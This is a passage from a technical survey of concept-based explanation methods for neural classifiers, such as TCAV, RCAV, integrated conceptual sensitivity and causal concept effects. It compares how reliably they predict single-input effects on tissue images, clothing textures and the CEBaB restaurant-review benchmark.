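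They keep the concept pictures fixed and increase the number of random pictures, N. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N. An input's sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient, so its variance shrinks at the same rate.

The score, however, counts signs. Write μ for the sensitivity that an input would have with unlimited random pictures, and σ/√N for the typical error with N of them. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of measuring a positive sensitivity is

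Φ(√N × μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If μ is zero, the probability is 0.5 for any N. More pictures bring the measured sensitivity closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin toss.

In practice μ only has to be small. If μ is a hundredth of σ, the probability of a positive sign is 54% with 100 random pictures, 57% with 300 and 84% with 10,000.

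Testing more photographs of zebras does not necessarily help either. They all share the same CAV, so a slight shift in it can change the sign of many sensitivities near zero at once.

Wenkmann and Garreau checked their results on image classifiers, a model that predicts income from census data, language models that classify film reviews, and models that combine images and text. They varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each value. The variance of the CAVs fell at roughly the predicted rate in every setting, but the variance of the scores stayed about the same in most of them. They write that an analyst might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

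To get a stable score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the results, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Other analysts can then reproduce the class-level score. But averaging does not establish which way the model responds on an input whose sensitivity is practically zero, because such an input gets a positive sign in about half of the runs, however many there are.

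### A graded vote

Standard TCAV in effect gives each input a vote of 1 or 0. Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, which replaces this with a graded vote, Φ(α × S), where S is the sensitivity and α sets how steeply the vote rises around zero. A very large α gives votes of 0 or 1, as in standard TCAV, while a very small α makes every vote close to 0.5.

Schnoor and colleagues estimate how much the CAV would vary between samples of examples, and use this to calculate a standard error for each input's sensitivity. They then set α to 1 divided by that standard error, which gives the vote a clear meaning. Here are three photographs whose sensitivities all have a standard error of 0.1.

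| Sensitivity | Standard vote | Graded vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −0.02 | 0 | 0.42 |

If the errors are normal and the analyst had no prior reason to expect one value over another, the graded vote is the probability that the input's underlying sensitivity is positive. For the middle photograph, there is a 69% chance that adding a little more of the concept, as the CAV would represent it with unlimited examples, would raise the logit. This probability is closer to what a photograph's owner wants to know than the share of positive responses in the class, because it is calculated from that photograph's gradient.

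The graded vote corrects for noise in the CAV, but it still reflects only the direction of a concept's effect, not its size. A sensitivity of 0.003 with a standard error of 0.001 gets the same vote as one of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. In the made-up bars network with a colour weight of 0.01, enough examples would bring the vote for colour close to 1 on every image, even though colour's effect is so small that repainting a bar would never change the decision.

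The probability also depends on which direction the analyst takes to be the concept. Schnoor and colleagues found this with photographs of birds, for which they computed two reference CAVs per attribute. The first compared all birds that had the attribute with all birds that did not, so it partly reflected differences between species. The second made the comparison within each species and averaged the results. The share of positive sensitivities could differ considerably between the two. The calibrated votes did best when the first CAV was the standard, but a more cautious setting of α was generally better when the second was.

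Schnoor and colleagues also disagree with the advice to split the examples among several runs. Under their assumptions, a single CAV trained on all the examples, with a suitable α, matches the expected result of the multi-run average and has no more variance. The bird experiments largely support this. Neither procedure corrects for poorly chosen examples.

### Other pictures, other directions

The choice of pictures can matter more than their number. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues trained CAVs on a scene-classification network for 32 everyday concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box". They trained two CAVs for each concept, one from each of two collections of labelled photographs. Both CAVs generally detected their concept well in photographs from their own collection. But the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.08,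 where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs, not the TCAV scores, so the scores could still agree by chance. But the CAVs point in such different directions that the sign of an input's sensitivity to one is a poor guide to its sensitivity to the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that these explanations apply only to images similar to those in the example set, which seriously limits their use for a photograph from another source.

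A CAV can also pick up a second concept that often occurs with the intended one. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of simple shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles. Red got a high TCAV score for this class, although it does not define the class. It did not get a high score when every shape could have any colour. They attribute the difference to the CAV for red, which pointed partly towards "triangle".

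They think it unlikely that the network used red, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images. This is weaker evidence than the repainted bars, because where only triangles are red, a network could treat red as an extra sign of a triangle without making a mistake.

Someone with access to the example pictures can also change the result on purpose. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) altered the pixel values of concept pictures by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. When they shifted the activations for pictures of stripes towards those for unrelated pictures, stripes no longer seemed important for zebras. They also made corgis seem important for the class "honeycomb" by shifting the activations for pictures of corgis towards those for honeycomb textures.

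The strength of the effect varied with the class, the concept and the layer, but the attack sometimes worked without access to the network under test. Pictures of stripes that Brown and Kvinge had altered using one network also hid the importance of stripes in two networks of different design.

In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues attacked the CAV itself, adjusting it until most of a class's sensitivities had the sign they wanted, which pushed the score towards 0 or 1. None of these attacks changes the network or the photographs it classifies, so every output stays the same and only the explanation changes.

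### Before applying a score to an input

An analyst using a class-level score for a single input should first check that the CAV can recognise the concept in new pictures. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for clinical signs in a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. The CAVs were 50–65% accurate when the comparison images were random, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the comparison images were ones that experts had labelled as free of the sign. It was 80–90% for irrelevant features such as dark corners or a ruler in the picture. A TCAV score for one of the clinical signs would be based on a direction that represents the sign poorly.

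The sign of the effect should also stay the same when the random pictures, the source of the concept pictures, or the layer changes. Nicolson and colleagues found that agreement between layers in a standard image classifier was high on average across 16 concepts and 6 classes, but in 14% of cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. They also recommend comparing the CAV with those of related concepts, which would have revealed the overlap between red and triangles. A permutation test, corrected for the number of concepts and layers, should replace the t-test.

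Colour in the bars network would pass several of these checks. Its CAV is perfectly accurate, and it might pass a permutation test, because the CAV represents colour and the small sensitivities have a consistent sign. The result from the third layer contradicts the results from the first two, but an analyst who tested only the first two layers would not have noticed.

Repainting the bars shows whether the model uses their colour. The analyst should therefore change the concept in at least some inputs and measure how much the output changes. If that is impossible, the next best test is to compare the size of the sensitivities with those for a concept that certainly matters at the same layer, as orientation does for the bars.

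Even if a score passes all these checks, anyone with the network and the input can calculate that input's own sensitivity and its standard error, so they don't need the share for the class.

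## Tissue images with changed contrast: testing scores on single images

An image's own concept sensitivity may not reliably predict how the network will respond when the concept changes. Researchers can test this directly by changing the concept in the image, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. Pfau and colleagues did this with microscope images of lymph nodes, because software can adjust the contrast of such an image without altering the tissue shown.

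### Equal slopes, unequal changes

The same sensitivity can go with a rise in the prediction from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9, as Schrouff and colleagues warned. One reason is the curve that turns logits into probabilities. In a classifier with two classes, the probability of the first class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the lead of its logit over the other one. The slope of this curve is p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 at a probability of 0.1 and also 0.09 at 0.9. Suppose two zebra photographs have these probabilities and stripes affect z equally in both. An analyst who measures the slope of the probability will get the same sensitivity for both. But if someone paints on stripes that add 4.4 points to z, the first photograph goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and the second only from 0.9 to 0.999.

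The second photograph shows saturation, where the output is already so close to its limit that the curve flattens out. Saturation can also hide the effect of a feature that produced most of the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an overview of methods that divide a prediction among an input's features, gives an example with one variable. As x goes from 0 to 1, the function 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Someone who looked only at that slope would conclude that x hardly matters.

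Kim and colleagues measure the slope of the logit instead of the slope of the probability. This only partly avoids saturation, because the layers before the logit can saturate too.

### A step of fixed length

RCAV, the method that Pfau and colleagues compared with TCAV on aprons and sharks, replaces the slope with a step of fixed length. An image's score is the change in the class probability when the analyst takes this step and reruns the upper layers:

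s(x) = p(f(x) + αv) − p(f(x))

As before, f is the lower part of the network and v is the CAV. The upper part, p, outputs the probability of the class instead of its logit. The main experiments use a step size α of 10. If the probability is 0.62 before the step and 0.67 after it, the image's score is 0.05.

The score reflects any nonlinearity in the upper layers between the two points. It can't correct for the lower layers, because RCAV never changes the image. The analyst has to assume that a step along the CAV changes the activations much as a real change in the image would. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that every method based on CAVs has this limitation.

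### Cancer slides with a planted clue

CAMELYON16 is a public collection of lymph-node images, some of which show cancer. Pfau and colleagues raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue, left the healthy tissue unchanged, and trained a network on the result. This imitates a common problem in medicine, where two hospitals use different scanners and a network learns to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

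They then changed the contrast of each image by 3%, which is almost invisible to a person, and recorded how much the network's prediction changed. That change is the individual effect of contrast on the prediction for that image, which they could compare with RCAV's scores and TCAV's sensitivity.

Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking of images by score matches their ranking by real change. It is the share of image pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.85 for RCAV and −0.09 for TCAV's sensitivity, the latter indistinguishable from chance. RCAV put 92% of pairs in the right order and TCAV's sensitivity 45%, where guessing would give 50%.

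Someone with two slides could therefore use RCAV to judge which slide's prediction depends more on contrast. A score for a single slide is less informative because its size depends on the step size. A score of 0.02, for example, does not mean that a 3% change in contrast would move the probability by 0.02. To convert scores into changes in probability, the analyst would need some images for which the real change is known.

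A ranking also doesn't show the direction of response, since two images can be in the right order even if both scores have the wrong sign. But when Pfau and colleagues fitted a line to the scores and the real changes, it passed close to the origin, so images with a score near zero hardly responded to the real change either. This gives some support for reading the direction of response from the score's sign.

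The actual changes in probability in the test were small, from about 0.001 to 0.1, so they could alter the decision only for images that were already close to the decision boundary. It remains open whether RCAV would rank images equally well if someone removed a concept entirely, such as all the stripes from a zebra.

The planted clue also made the task easier. Contrast separated the two classes in training, which favoured a strong and consistent response to it. A bias that arises by accident may be weaker and affect some images differently from others.

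### Is the slope to blame?

The 45% figure comes from an early layer of the network. Pfau and colleagues repeated the comparison at three later layers, where TCAV's sensitivity performed better.

| Layer | Pairs in the right order, RCAV | Pairs in the right order, TCAV's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b (earliest) | 92% | 45% |
| Mixed 5c | 89% | 68% |
| Mixed 6d | 83% | 69% |
| Mixed 7b (latest) | 91% | 70% |

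RCAV is ahead at every layer, but the claim that TCAV's sensitivity is no better than chance holds only for the first.

Pfau and colleagues think TCAV's sensitivity failed because a slope is too crude an approximation, even for such a small change in contrast. Their own figures for different step sizes make this doubtful, since measuring over a very short step is practically the same as measuring a slope.

 

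At the earliest layer in this run, scores computed with a step size of 10 put 94% of pairs in the right order, compared with 81% for a step size of 0.1. The gap was smaller when comparing an image from the quarter that responded most with one from the rest. The first image scored higher 94% of the time with the longer step and 93% with the shorter one. The average score grew in proportion to the step size, from 0.00002 at 0.1 to 0.002 at 10, as it would if the upper layers were close to linear over that distance.

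A more likely cause is how Pfau and colleagues calculated TCAV's sensitivity. They describe it as a cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the gradient and the CAV and ignores the gradient's length. For example, with the CAV (0.8, 0.6), images with gradients (3, 1) and (0.03, 0.01) both have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, although the model's output responds a hundred times as strongly for the first image. A measure that ignores this difference will be poor at ranking images by how strongly the output responds. Kim and colleagues' original formula keeps the gradient's length, so it might have given a better result than −0.09.

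### Spirals and zigzags on clothing

For a second test, Pfau and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, and replaced the surface of each item with a texture. In the training pictures, all T-shirts had spirals, other shirts had zigzags, and the remaining clothes had dots or stripes. To measure the real effect of a texture, they blended the spirals on a T-shirt 10% of the way towards zigzags and recorded the change in the prediction.

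RCAV put 64% of pairs in the right order and TCAV's sensitivity 53%, which correspond to tau values of about 0.28 and 0.06. RCAV was better than guessing, but it got 36% of the pairs wrong, compared with 8% for the tissue images. This result also depended on the layer, as RCAV worked best at two neighbouring layers and detected nothing at the others. An analyst without the altered pictures would not have known which layers to choose.

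Pfau and colleagues explain the difference between the datasets by how consistently each network represents the concept. For each image, they subtracted the activations after the change from those before it to get that image's concept direction. A single CAV could represent these directions perfectly if they were all the same. They calculated how accurately the best single direction could reproduce all of them.

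| Layer | Contrast in tissue | Texture on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Conv2d 3b | 50% | 24% |
| Mixed 5c | 37% | 40% |
| Mixed 6d | 80% | 40% |
| Mixed 7b | 84% | 44% |

At three of the four layers, a single direction represents contrast much better than texture. This makes sense, since a change in contrast affects the whole picture in the same way, while a zigzag can lie across a sleeve in one picture and a collar in another. This difference doesn't fully explain how well RCAV ordered the tissue pairs, because at the fourth layer, Mixed 5c, a single direction fits contrast slightly worse than texture, yet RCAV still ordered 89% of the pairs correctly.

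### An image's own concept direction

Even where one direction would be adequate, the usual CAV may point in a different one. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin or extra brightness in an X-ray of a hand. As in the tissue test, the difference in activations within each pair gave the true direction for that image.

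They compared these directions with two kinds of CAV. One came from a linear classifier, as in TCAV, and the other was the mean activations of the images with the concept minus the mean of those without it. The classifier separated the two groups better, but the difference of means was closer to the true directions at all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined. A classifier is trained to find the boundary that best separates the groups, and tilting its direction to avoid unrelated variation in the images can often improve the separation.

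This tilt can reverse the result for a single image. Pahde and colleagues generated pictures of artificial birds in which one body part defined each species and the other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part. For some birds with a defining wing, the classifier's CAV gave a negative sensitivity to the wing, because noise from elsewhere in the picture outweighed the wing's positive contribution. The CAV computed from the difference of means gave the correct, positive sign. A longer step along the classifier's CAV would not have helped, because its direction was wrong.

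### Averaging the slope along a path

Schrouff and colleagues deal with saturation by averaging the slope over a path. Their score, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), compares the image's activations a with a baseline a′, a set of activations that stands for the absence of information. In words, the formula is

ICS = (distance from a′ to a in the direction of the CAV) × (average sensitivity on the straight line from a′ to a)

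The method builds on integrated gradients, which does the same for single pixels. In the earlier example, the slope of 1 − e^(−5x) is 0.034 at the end of the path, but the average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.993, equal to the function's rise over that interval.

The analyst has to choose the baseline. It can be the activations of a black or white image, or the nearest activations at which the network is undecided. Schrouff and colleagues also propose the "concept-forgetting" baseline, a′ = a − λv, which starts from the image's own activations and moves them away from the concept by an amount λ. The path then runs along the CAV, and adding up the slopes along it gives the total change in the output. The formula reduces to

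ICS = h(a) − h(a − λv)

where h is the upper part of the network, this time ending in the class probability. No averaging is necessary, only two runs of the upper layers. This is almost the same calculation as RCAV, except that it takes the concept away instead of adding it.

With other baselines, the score has a different meaning. For the last layer of a classifier with two classes and an undecided baseline, Schrouff and colleagues derive

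ICS = c² × (p − 0.5)

where c is the cosine similarity between the CAV and the weights of the last layer. If the probability is 0.9, a concept with c = 0.5 gets a score of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. But a concept with c = −0.5, which counts against the class, also gets 0.1. The image has less of this second concept than the baseline does, and its absence favours the class. The sign of the score therefore doesn't show the direction of response. It shows on which side of 0.5 the output lies, and it does so for every concept.

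Squaring c also makes the score more sensitive to the choice of examples. If a poor choice reduces c from 0.5 to 0.1, a score of 0.1 falls to 0.004. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of examples per activation from 30 to 0.1 in the coloured-bars experiment, the gap between used and unused concepts shrank from 0.45 to 0.15. A small score may mean that the concept hardly matters for the image or that the CAV is inaccurate.

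### Objects pasted onto scenes

Schrouff and colleagues also tested ICS on the networks trained with objects pasted onto scenes, such as a backpack in a bamboo forest. TCAV scores had been unstable on these networks. As before, they took a concept's score in the network that uses it and subtracted its highest score in the network that does not, so a good method should give a large difference. These are the median differences at the last layer of a ResNet for each of three baselines.

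| Concept | Concept-forgetting | Black image | Undecided output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bowling alley | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

All the differences are positive and vary little when the examples change, but the choice of baseline changes them by a factor of ten or more. It also changes their order, since the bamboo forest ranks above the backpack with the first two baselines and below it with the third. At an earlier layer, the differences for objects were close to zero even with the concept-forgetting baseline.

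The scores also depend on λ. Schrouff and colleagues note that a small λ gives every concept a low score, and a large one can make every direction look relevant. They used 100 here and left how to choose it to later work.

This experiment supports ICS as a class-level measure, because each figure in the table is based on averages over many images. It does not check whether the score for a single picture matches the effect of removing the backpack from that picture. For single pictures, Schrouff and colleagues offer plausible illustrations rather than a test. In three hand-picked zebra photographs, as the camera gets closer, the score for stripes rises and the score for "horse" falls.

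They also caution that the shifted activations in the concept-forgetting baseline may not correspond to any real image without the concept. In one experiment, they moved an image's activations to the opposite side of the concept boundary and searched for an input that would produce them. The input they found looked identical to the original, and the network made the same prediction for it.

Other researchers have also relied on averages to check scores for single images. De Santis and colleagues combine integrated gradients with a map of where the concept appears. In their experiment with misleading tags, the average scores for cucumbers and for the "T" tag followed the network's accuracy much better than TCAV scores did. *CAVLI*, by Shukla, Bharati and Turk, measures whether the parts of a picture that the network associates with a concept also matter to its decision. They checked their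 averages against TCAV scores, which is a weak test because TCAV can itself be wrong about a class. The two methods also disagreed in some cases. For GoogLeNet's zebra class, grassland scored higher than stripes with CAVLI (0.26 to 0.17) but lower with TCAV (0.62 to 0.78).

### Forty pictures and 78 people

Schrouff and colleagues also asked people to predict a network's output. The 78 participants, all machine learning researchers or practitioners, saw 40 pictures from the internet and guessed whether the network's top answer for each would be "zebra". Many of the pictures were unusual, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

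Everyone received basic information, including example training pictures and the fact that the network recognises 92% of the photographs labelled as zebras. One group received nothing else. The second also saw how much the network relies on six concepts, such as stripes and savannah, across the zebra class. The third saw these class-level results and the ICS scores for each picture.

| Explanation | Participants | Mean accuracy | Agreement between participants (kappa) |
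|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Class-level | 28 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Class-level and input-level | 23 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

On average, people without an explanation got about 28 of the 40 pictures right, those with the class-level explanation 26, and those with both 33. The second group's slightly lower score was significant on its own (p = 0.03) but might not be after correction for multiple comparisons. The third group's improvement remained significant after correction.

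The class-level result is unsurprising given how the score is calculated. Knowing that stripes matter for zebras in general doesn't help much with a striped animal that may or may not be a zebra. Schrouff and colleagues rightly point out that their unusual pictures put class-level explanations at a disadvantage, but these are also the pictures for which someone would want an explanation.

The third group's success is harder to interpret because the scores may have revealed the answer. The instructions said that a clearly positive score made "zebra" more likely and a clearly negative score made it less likely. For the zebra-donkey cross, every score was close to zero, and the network's answer was "not zebra". A participant could predict this correctly without knowing how stripes affect the network. The analyst must also run the network on a picture to calculate its scores, so the output is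 already available by then.

The gain was also smaller on pictures the network got wrong, where it would have been most useful. Accuracy rose from 0.66 without an explanation to 0.84 with both kinds on pictures the network classified correctly. On the 11 pictures it misclassified, accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.74, which could be chance. Some participants wondered whether the six concepts covered everything that mattered, and a missing concept is most likely to play a part when a network makes a mistake.

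### Tests from 2026

More recent studies also intervene on single inputs, and several check whether the output changes, not just by how much. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase concepts from an image's activations and check whether the predicted class changes. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep the prediction or to change it.

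Images of the same class often had different sets of concepts. For some pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the network's answer. For others, changing the answer required erasing both "bay" and "countryside". RCAV and ICS examine one concept at a time, so they could give both concepts a low score here. A few short sets covered most images in a group and also applied to new images that the network treated in the same way. Their use for prediction is therefore limited, because someone has to know the network's output first. Erasing a concept can also disturb other concepts, and it changes the activations rather than the picture.

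*Why Fake?* (2026) applies a similar idea to detectors of manipulated images. One experiment transfers the concepts of one image into the activations of another and checks whether the detector's prediction changes accordingly. Another adds or removes particular concepts to correct the detector's mistakes. Both come closer to testing the output than a ranking of small changes in probability does.

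How well an explanation matches an intervention still varies from case to case. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) masks parts of medical images and measures how closely the model's response to a concept follows the masking. Blood vessels were the best concept in one type of model, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.71 across four datasets. This result covers only the model's recognition of the vessels, which is the first step from picture to output, and not a diagnosis.

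A model's output can also change for reasons other than the concept. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) studied six systems that look for unusual events in surveillance videos. They described each video as a network of people, actions and outcomes, removed some of these elements, and used a generative model to rebuild the numbers the detectors receive. Removing the chains of events that led to an outcome changed the detectors' scores far more than removing the same number of random elements, although both changed the numbers by about the same amount. But when they trained the generative model to make the different versions less alike, the change in score depended on how much the numbers had changed, regardless of which content was removed.

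The same could happen with RCAV, since a step of length 10 in almost any direction may change the output. Shuffled labels help, as they do with class-level scores. Schrouff and colleagues compare each image's score with its scores for CAVs trained on shuffled labels, and treat it as meaningful only if it differs clearly from them.

Like the tissue and clothing tests, these studies show that the effect of a change can differ between inputs of the same class, but most of them change activations or other internal numbers rather than the input. Realistic altered images are harder to make when no simple filter can adjust the concept. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presents a tool that generates altered versions of cancer tissue images to reveal which features are associated with a classifier's predictions. Researchers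 could use such images to repeat the contrast test for features that pathologists care about, if they can confirm that the generator changed only the intended feature.

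## Rewritten texts: predicting how a concept changes one output

It is easy to rewrite a restaurant review so that it complains about the food instead of praising it, but hard to produce a photograph of the same zebra without its stripes. Researchers have collected thousands of pairs of original and rewritten texts to test whether explanation methods can estimate how a concept changes a model's output for a single text without using the rewritten version.

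### One difference and the mean of many

Let f be the model, x a text, and x′ a version of it in which someone has changed the concept C from the value c to the value c′. The individual concept effect, which the literature calls the individual causal concept effect or ICaCE, is

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = f(x′) − f(x)

The average concept effect goes back to Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*:

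CaCE(c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

E is the mean over all inputs, and "do" means setting the concept to a value while leaving alone everything that does not depend on it. This differs from selecting inputs that already have the value. Diners who praise the food often praise the service too, so comparing existing reviews would mix the two effects.

With n pairs of original and rewritten texts, the average effect is the mean of the individual ones, because a difference between two means is the same as the mean of the differences:

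CaCE = [ICaCE(x₁) + ICaCE(x₂) + … + ICaCE(xₙ)] / n

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars overall. If the lobster is terrible and the rest stays the same, the rating drops to two. The table below adds three similar reviews. All the ratings in the table are made-up model outputs.

| Rest of the review | Stars if the lobster is terrible | Stars if it is excellent | Individual effect |
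|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent decor, rude waiter | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Excellent decor, friendly waiter | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Lousy decor, rude waiter | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing else mentioned | 1 | 5 | +4 |

The average effect is two stars, which is exactly the effect in the first two reviews. In the third, better lobster makes no difference to the rating, and in the fourth it makes the largest difference the scale allows.

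### The same score for an effect of 0 and of 0.58

Goyal and colleagues wanted to replace class-level scores such as TCAV's. They tested their own measure and TCAV on pictures of coloured bars, which Schrouff and colleagues also used later. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, but the network learned to ignore colour. Repainting a bar did not change the network's prediction, so the average effect of colour was zero, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

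In another dataset, both proportions were 99%. This network did use colour, with an average effect of 0.58 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and its TCAV score was again 1.00. It was therefore impossible to tell from the two TCAV scores alone which network would change its output if a bar were repainted.

Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce the counterfactuals for images that can't simply be repainted. In one method, the model generated pairs of new images that differed only in the concept, which gives the concept's average effect but not its effect on any existing image. In the other, the model altered the concept in an existing image, which gives the effect on that image as well as the average.

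The invented pairs often estimated the average effect much more accurately than the mean of the individual estimates did. For the bars with a true average of 0.58, the pairs gave 0.59 and the individual estimates averaged 0.30. For photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, the true average was 0.69, the pairs gave 0.65 and the individual estimates averaged 0.35. The two approaches gave similar results on coloured digits and on photographs of blond celebrities. A generator can therefore reproduce the average effect well and still be a poor tool for a single image.

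### Fifteen thousand restaurant reviews

CEBaB was the first large test of concept explanations on real texts with human-written counterfactuals. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them with a specific goal, such as making the service bad or removing any mention of noise, while keeping everything else constant. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text as positive, negative or unknown on food, service, ambiance and noise, and five people gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

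In 99% of the workers' edits, the majority label for the edited concept matched the goal. But two people can rewrite the same review differently. Among 176 pairs of edits with the same original and goal, most differed by at most one star in their final ratings. An "individual effect" measured with one rewritten text therefore includes some noise from the choice of words.

The models in the test predicted the overall rating from the text. One of them was BERT, a small language model that researchers often fine-tune for classification. The table shows how much BERT's predicted ratings and people's ratings rose on average when a concept changed from negative to positive.

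| Concept | BERT, average effect in stars | People, average effect in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

BERT gives food the most weight, as people do, and it overreacts to service by almost half a star.

Abraham and colleagues scored explanation methods on individual effects rather than these averages, because they think the most practical question is why a model produces a certain output for an actual input. They asked each method to estimate the effect for each pair and measured the error. The model's output is a list of probabilities, one per rating, so an effect is a list of changes in those probabilities. They compared the true and estimated lists in three ways. The cosine distance measures only the difference in direction, the difference in length measures only the difference in size, and the Euclidean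 distance reflects both.

Suppose a model has two outputs, "bad" and "good", and an edit changes their probabilities by −0.4 and +0.4. An estimate of −0.2 and +0.2 has the right direction, so its cosine distance is 0, but it is 0.28 too short. An estimate of +0.4 and −0.4 has the right length but the opposite direction, so its cosine distance is 2, the maximum.

### Another diner's review

As a baseline, Abraham and colleagues used a simple form of matching. To estimate what would happen if the lobster were terrible, they looked for someone else's review with the labels that the rewritten text should have (bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise). They subtracted the model's output for the original review from its output for the matched one. A separate classifier supplied the labels, so the method needed no human labels for the original review.

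Among the other methods, CONEXP estimates the effect as the mean output for all reviews with good food minus the mean for all reviews with bad food, so every review gets the same estimate. S-Learner fits a simple regression that predicts the model's output from the four concept labels, then changes one label to estimate its effect. INLP removes from the activations any information a linear classifier could use to detect the concept, and CausaLM trains a second model whose representation of the text lacks the concept.

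ConceptSHAP divides credit among concepts by adding them one at a time. Suppose a reconstruction of the model's activations gives a 0.2 probability of five stars with no concepts, 0.6 with food only, 0.4 with service only and 0.7 with both. Food adds 0.4 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, so its credit is the mean, 0.35. The original method divides accuracy this way, and Abraham and colleagues adapted it to divide the output probabilities for a single text.

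These are the errors for BERT with five ratings, where lower is better.

| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random estimates | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

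Matching had the smallest error for size and practically tied with INLP for direction, but S-Learner did better on the combined measure. No other method beat the baseline by more than 0.01 or 0.02 on any measure, and TCAV and ConceptSHAP did worse than it on all three. For direction, TCAV was no better than random estimates and ConceptSHAP was worse.

TCAV's seemingly respectable combined error of 0.82 probably means very little, because its estimates must have been close to zero. If a method estimated "no change" for every review, its error for size would equal its combined error for size and direction, since both would be the length of the true effect. TCAV's two errors are close here (0.78 for size and 0.82 combined), and closer still when the model has only three ratings (0.55 and 0.56) or two (0.30 and 0.31). With two other models, GPT-2 and an LSTM, near-zero estimates were enough for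 TCAV to beat matching on the combined measure, although its estimates of direction were still no better than random.

### What TCAV had to work with

It is fair to object that TCAV was not designed to predict how a concept changes one output. The original method returns a share of inputs, which Abraham and colleagues replaced with each text's concept sensitivity, mapped to the range from −1 to 1. To convert that slope into a change in output, an analyst would need to know how far the activations move when a review describes the lobster as terrible instead of excellent, and TCAV does not provide that distance.

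The test also gave TCAV less information than some of the other methods. Matching, S-Learner and CONEXP all used the direction of the edit, such as from positive to negative. TCAV used only the text and the concept, so it had to return the same estimate for a review whether the editor was going to describe the food as terrible or remove any mention of it.

The choice of training examples made the task even harder. Abraham and colleagues trained the CAV for food to separate reviews that express a view on the food, good or bad, from reviews that do not. The resulting direction represents whether a review judges the food, so there is no reason to expect a step along it to resemble a change from bad food to good. A CAV trained to separate reviews of good food from reviews of bad food might have done better, but they did not report one.

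This defence is only partly convincing, because INLP also had no information about the direction of the edit, yet it was among the best methods at predicting the direction of the effect. The original text strongly suggests that direction. If a review complains about the food, the editor can only improve the description of the food or remove it, and both raise the rating on average. INLP's estimates partly reflected this for BERT but not for GPT-2, where its direction error was 1.00.

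CEBaB shows that the sensitivities behind TCAV scores, with CAVs of this kind, are poor predictors of how an edit to one review will change the model's output, but not that the scores are false as descriptions of a class.

### Which of two changes matters more

Many explanation methods return scores on a scale of their own, and it seems harsh to mark them down for not matching a change in probability. A weaker requirement comes from Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks two changes in the same order as their true average effects. With S for the method's score,

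S(change 1) > S(change 2) if and only if CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2)

They argue that any faithful explanation must meet at least this condition. They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always meet it, while any method that only looks for patterns in observed data can fail it. The first result assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce the same average prediction as real interventions would, which is a strong assumption for rewritten texts. The proof of the second result adds a hidden common cause that reverses the true order of two effects without changing the observed data, so the method's scores cannot change.

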